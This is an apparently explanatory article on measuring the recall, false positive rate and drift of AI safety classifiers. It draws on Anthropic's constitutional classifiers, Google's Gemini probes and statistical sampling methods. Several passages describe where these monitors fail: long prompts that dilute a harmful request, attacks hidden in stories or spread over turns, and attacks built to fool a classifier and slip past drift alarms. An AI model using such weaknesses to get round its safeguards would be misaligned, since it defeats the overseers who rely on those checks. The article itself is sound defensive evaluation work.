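The denominator in the earlier formula for the precision of pseudo-labels is the flag rate:

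flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f

Here π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The second term can't exceed the flag rate, so f is at most the flag rate divided by (1 − π). When harm is rare, this bound is close to the flag rate.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and 0.01% of traffic is harmful. Then f is between 0.04%, if the classifier catches all the harm, and 0.05%, if it catches none. The provider therefore knows the false positive rate quite precisely, but the recall could be anything from 0 to 100%.

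Labelling a few hundred flagged exchanges gives an estimate of the classifier's precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. If the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and 20% of those exchanges are harmful, correct flags make up 0.01% of traffic and false alarms 0.04%. The only remaining unknown is how many unflagged exchanges are harmful.

A provider can also use the flag rate to set the threshold. It scores a sample of ordinary conversations and picks the score that only, say, 0.1% of them exceed. The sample has to be large. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, only ten would be above that threshold, and the true flag rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%.

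### Anthropic's shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, whose users differ from Anthropic's customers. In the two-stage system, that rate applied to the second classifier when used alone. They set the first classifier's threshold using known attacks instead, making it low enough to send the vast majority of them to the second.

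The final system also has two stages. A probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the two models' raw scores. Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Of all traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the system flagged 0.05%.

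In a shadow deployment, the model finishes its response even if the classifier flags the exchange, so reviewers can later judge the whole exchange unless another filter blocked the query. But users don't know about the new classifier, so a shadow deployment can't measure how they would change their behaviour once it blocked them.

The table compares the four systems. The live figures for the first three come from their first week in use.

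| System | Live queries flagged | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The thresholds set on WildChat produced lower flag rates on live traffic, and the size of the drop varied by system. A public log can therefore give a provider a reasonable starting threshold, but the provider still has to measure the flag rate on its own traffic.

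Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the rate on all queries. The two rates are nearly equal when harmful queries are rare. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from its original system's 0.38%. But the team's newer version of the original design flagged only 0.073%, so most of the drop didn't come from the exchange classifier or the probe.

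The flag rate can't measure recall, so Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. With only one discovery, the true rate could be up to about 28 per million attempts, so the ranking in the last column is uncertain. That column also measures how hard the system is to break, not the share of real harmful exchanges it catches.

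Cunningham and colleagues suggest using training data closer to production traffic and adding synthetic examples that teach the classifier where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies. Either might reduce false alarms, but they didn't test them.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind did use real traffic to train the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless examples included random chat and coding traffic with personal details removed. Treating random traffic as harmless is an easy way to use unlabelled data, and it introduces few wrong labels when attacks are rare. The team trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, so that the probe couldn't score well just by learning the habits of one product's users.

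The team set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Lowering the threshold was therefore worthwhile only if it reduced the share of missed attacks by at least 10 percentage points for each point it added to the false positive rate. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, these weights would imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A provider choosing such weights should work out what they imply at the prevalence of attacks in its own traffic.

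Long inputs caused the worst failures. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which it made by adding a request to large amounts of code.

| How the detector combines information from the tokens | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe, weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% |
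| Probe, highest average over any ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Probe, highest single-token scores | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Averaging over a million tokens dilutes a short harmful request until it barely affects the score. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. The team selected the probe that uses a ten-token average, a compromise between the two, for further tests. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

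The probe with a weighted average flagged none of the ordinary long prompts, so it would have looked perfect on unlabelled traffic even though it missed 88% of the attacks.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model. The probe classifies prompts it scores very low or very high, and the language model classifies the rest. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is better supported than the gain in accuracy. Choosing how many cases to pass on requires labels, but a provider can measure the resulting cost on unlabelled traffic.

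The selected probe's recall depended heavily on the kind of attack. It missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden in a story. A provider can't calculate overall recall on its own traffic from these figures unless it knows how common each kind of attack is there.

### Estimating recall

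To estimate recall, a provider has to label some of the exchanges that its classifier didn't flag. Suppose people check 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and find no harm. The 95% upper bound on the share of harmful exchanges is the p that solves

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

which is about 0.1%. In 10 million exchanges, this still allows about 10,000 misses. If the classifier correctly flagged 1,000 harmful exchanges, its recall could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. To show that recall is at least about 90%, people would have to check around 300,000 exchanges without finding any harm. At 57 seconds each, that would take about 4,750 hours.

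In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied how to reduce this work. The Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define the term. They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but had a recall of only 33%.

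Of the comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating a share p to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence requires labelling about 96 × (1 − p)/p randomly sampled items. That is about 2,250 items for these comments, but about 960,000 if only 0.01% of unflagged items are harmful.

Sampling by score band can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate how many harmful items the classifier misses. The provider sorts unflagged items into bands by score and has people label a random sample from each band. It then multiplies the share labelled harmful in each band by the number of items in that band, and adds the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the misses even if the scores are poor, because people decide which items are harmful. In the best case, Wei and colleagues needed about half as many labels as with random sampling.

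Here is a hypothetical example with 10 million unflagged exchanges.

| Score band | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 99% | 9,900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Next 0.9% | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| Highest 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |

The estimate is 680 misses, but the lowest band could still contain up to about 30,000. If the aim was to rule out a large number of misses, splitting the labels equally was a mistake. The most efficient split gives each band labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the band's harmful share. Even if only one exchange in 100,000 in the lowest band were harmful, that band should get more than 80% of the labels.

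Nobody knows these shares in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each band and using the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add two imaginary items to each pilot, one harmful and one harmless, so that a band with no harm in its pilot still gets some of the remaining labels. They also recommend bands with equal numbers of items, but when harm is very rare, this could put most of the likely misses into the top band, and a provider may do better with narrower bands there.

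### Prediction-powered inference

The provider can also run a language model on all the unflagged exchanges and use human labels to correct the model's answers. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the general method, which combines many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives this formula for an average:

estimate = λ × (average prediction on the unlabelled items) + average of (label − λ × prediction) on the labelled items

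Labels and predictions are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The last term corrects for the model's errors, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, as long as people label a random sample.

Suppose a language model marks 0.30% of a million unflagged exchanges as harmful. People label another 5,000, of which the model marks 18 as harmful. They find 10 harmful ones, including 9 that the model marked. With λ = 1, the estimate is

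0.30% + (10 − 18)/5,000 = 0.14%

The labels alone would give 10/5,000, or 0.20%. The new estimate is lower because the labelled sample happened to contain a higher share of exchanges that the model marks as harmful than the larger pool did.

In this example, however, λ = 1 makes the estimate no more precise than one from the human labels alone. The model and the people disagreed on 10 exchanges, as many as were harmful, so the correction is as noisy as the labels-only estimate. With more disagreements, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the labels-only one. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method by choosing λ automatically. The best value here is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.17%.

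According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the number of labels needed by roughly R² × 100%, where R is the correlation between predictions and labels. When harm is rare, R² is approximately the model's precision multiplied by its recall. In the example, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.9, so the provider needs about 45% fewer labels.

The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because it depends on the language model's precision and recall on exchanges the classifier has already passed, where harm is harder to recognise. If the language model misses the same harm as the classifier, the estimate stays unbiased but the provider saves almost no labels.

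The usual confidence interval can also be misleading when harm is very rare. If the people and the model agree that all 3,000 labelled exchanges are harmless, the correction and its estimated variance are both zero. The interval then becomes very narrow, although the model could still be missing harm in up to 0.1% of exchanges. An exact bound like the one for 3,000 clean exchanges is safer in this case.

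A provider that already knows a model's error rates might try to calculate prevalence from them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a language model's error rates, measured on human-labelled examples, to correct the rates it reports. For a safety classifier, rearranging the flag-rate formula gives

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, with a false positive rate (f) of 0.04% and recall (r) of 90%, the estimated prevalence is 0.011%. If the actual false positive rate is 0.045%, the estimate falls by half. The correction therefore works for common behaviour but is very unreliable when harm is rarer than false alarms.

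### Choosing labels one at a time

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a model choose each item to label after learning from the previous labels. Averaging these labels would give a biased estimate, because the model picks uncertain items more often. Their method divides each correction by the probability of picking that item, so the correction for an item with ten times the usual chance of being picked counts a tenth as much. Every unlabelled item must keep some chance of being picked.

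With this method, a provider could use the same labels for training and to estimate recall if it records the selection probabilities. This wouldn't work if it always selected the items with scores closest to 0.5, because the other items would have no chance of selection.

Across eight datasets, the method was more efficient than an older sequential method in the vast majority of settings. Results against random sampling and ordinary prediction-powered inference were mixed, and Wu and colleagues found that the extra adaptivity sometimes reduced efficiency. Their first variance formula sometimes produced intervals that were too narrow, so they added a correction. For a single estimate of recall, sampling by score band is simpler and probably good enough.

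### Drift alarms

A recall estimate applies to the sampled traffic. In the 2023 jailbreak experiment, a fixed classifier missed more attacks as the attacks changed. A provider can't label a large sample every day, but it can monitor the classifier's scores for changes.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests a simple alarm of this kind. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 98% of the earlier scores but only 70% of the latest ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.28. To limit false alarms, the alarm goes off only when the statistic exceeds the 97th percentile of the highest values it reached in 50 streams without a shift.

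The experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each shifted stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the shift and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off. It eventually went off in every shifted stream, so the failures were all false alarms.

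This test was much easier than real monitoring, because the traffic switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When only part of the traffic shifted, the alarm detected the change reliably only if the shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the total. In a simulation, methods that accumulate small changes over time detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. That share is still a hundred times the prevalence of self-harm in OpenAI's prompts.

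Ordinary variation in harmless traffic can also trigger the alarm. When the harmless traffic included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. A provider should therefore calibrate the alarm on its own recent traffic, including weekends and school holidays if usage changes then.

The alarm is weakest against attacks that fool the classifier, because these get the same low scores as harmless prompts. In one test, one classifier's alarm missed a stream of attacks designed against that classifier in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing embeddings can detect some changes that don't affect the scores, but it can't identify which unusual prompts are harmful.

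An alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier has become less accurate. The scores might have changed because thousands of students started asking chemistry questions, all of which the classifier labelled correctly. The sensible response is to have people label a sample of the new traffic.

### Adjusting the threshold after a shift

Adjusting the threshold every week to keep the flag rate at 0.1% would limit false alarms, but it would also hide a wave of attacks. If the share of harmful prompts rose from 0.01% to 0.2%, the provider would have to raise the threshold until at least half of those prompts went unflagged.

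A more careful approach reweights old labelled examples to resemble the new traffic. If a type of prompt is three times as common as before, each old example of it counts three times. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* combines this reweighting with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide when a classifier should give no verdict. The method produces a set of plausible labels, which was meant to include the true label 90% of the time.

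The reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. A small model estimated the weights by learning to tell old prompts from new ones, and it separated them perfectly. Every old prompt therefore looked unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped on a set of real jailbreaks, where coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, Google's open-weight classifier. But all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for an ordinary change in topics.

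Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how many labels a provider needs for a formal guarantee. They certify a group of automatic decisions if an exact binomial test on the labels rules out an error rate above a chosen limit. With a 10% limit and at most a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, 29 labelled decisions are just enough if all are correct, because 0.9^29 is about 0.047.

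The number of labels needed rises quickly as the true error rate approaches the limit. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 labels for an 80% chance of getting a certificate. With 50 groups, such as 50 categories of harm, each needs 450, because all 50 must share the allowed 5% chance of a mistake. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

Such a certificate could cover the precision of a safety classifier's automatic blocks. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic when only 0.01% is harmful has a precision of at most 20%, so the provider could not validly certify it at 90%, however many labels it collected. The provider would have to raise the threshold, or send flagged traffic to a second classifier or a person before blocking anything.

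Priye and colleagues also tested how a change in traffic affects a certificate, using requests to a virtual assistant. When they raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%, the precision of the decisions fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target. Reweighting with the true proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests automatically. With estimated proportions, it handled 68.7% at a precision of 86.7%, still below the target.

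### Changes in what counts as harmful

Reweighting can correct only for changes in the inputs. Suppose a provider bans help with gambling and users keep sending the same queries. The classifier's scores, flag rate and embeddings stay the same because they depend only on the text. Its recall still falls, since requests for gambling help that it doesn't flag now count as misses. In semi-supervised learning notation, p(x) hasn't changed but p(harmful | x) has, and unlabelled text contains no information about that change.

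In a simulation, Priye and colleagues turned some correct decisions into errors without changing the inputs. When 5% of the confident correct decisions became errors, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system could handle only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, it could no longer certify any decisions.

A provider that changes its own policy can relabel its test set immediately. Other changes come without notice, for example when a harmless phrase becomes a code word for a drug. Only regular human labelling of current traffic can reveal these changes, and small ones take many labels to detect. In the same simulation, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change in only 11.3% of cases during the test period.
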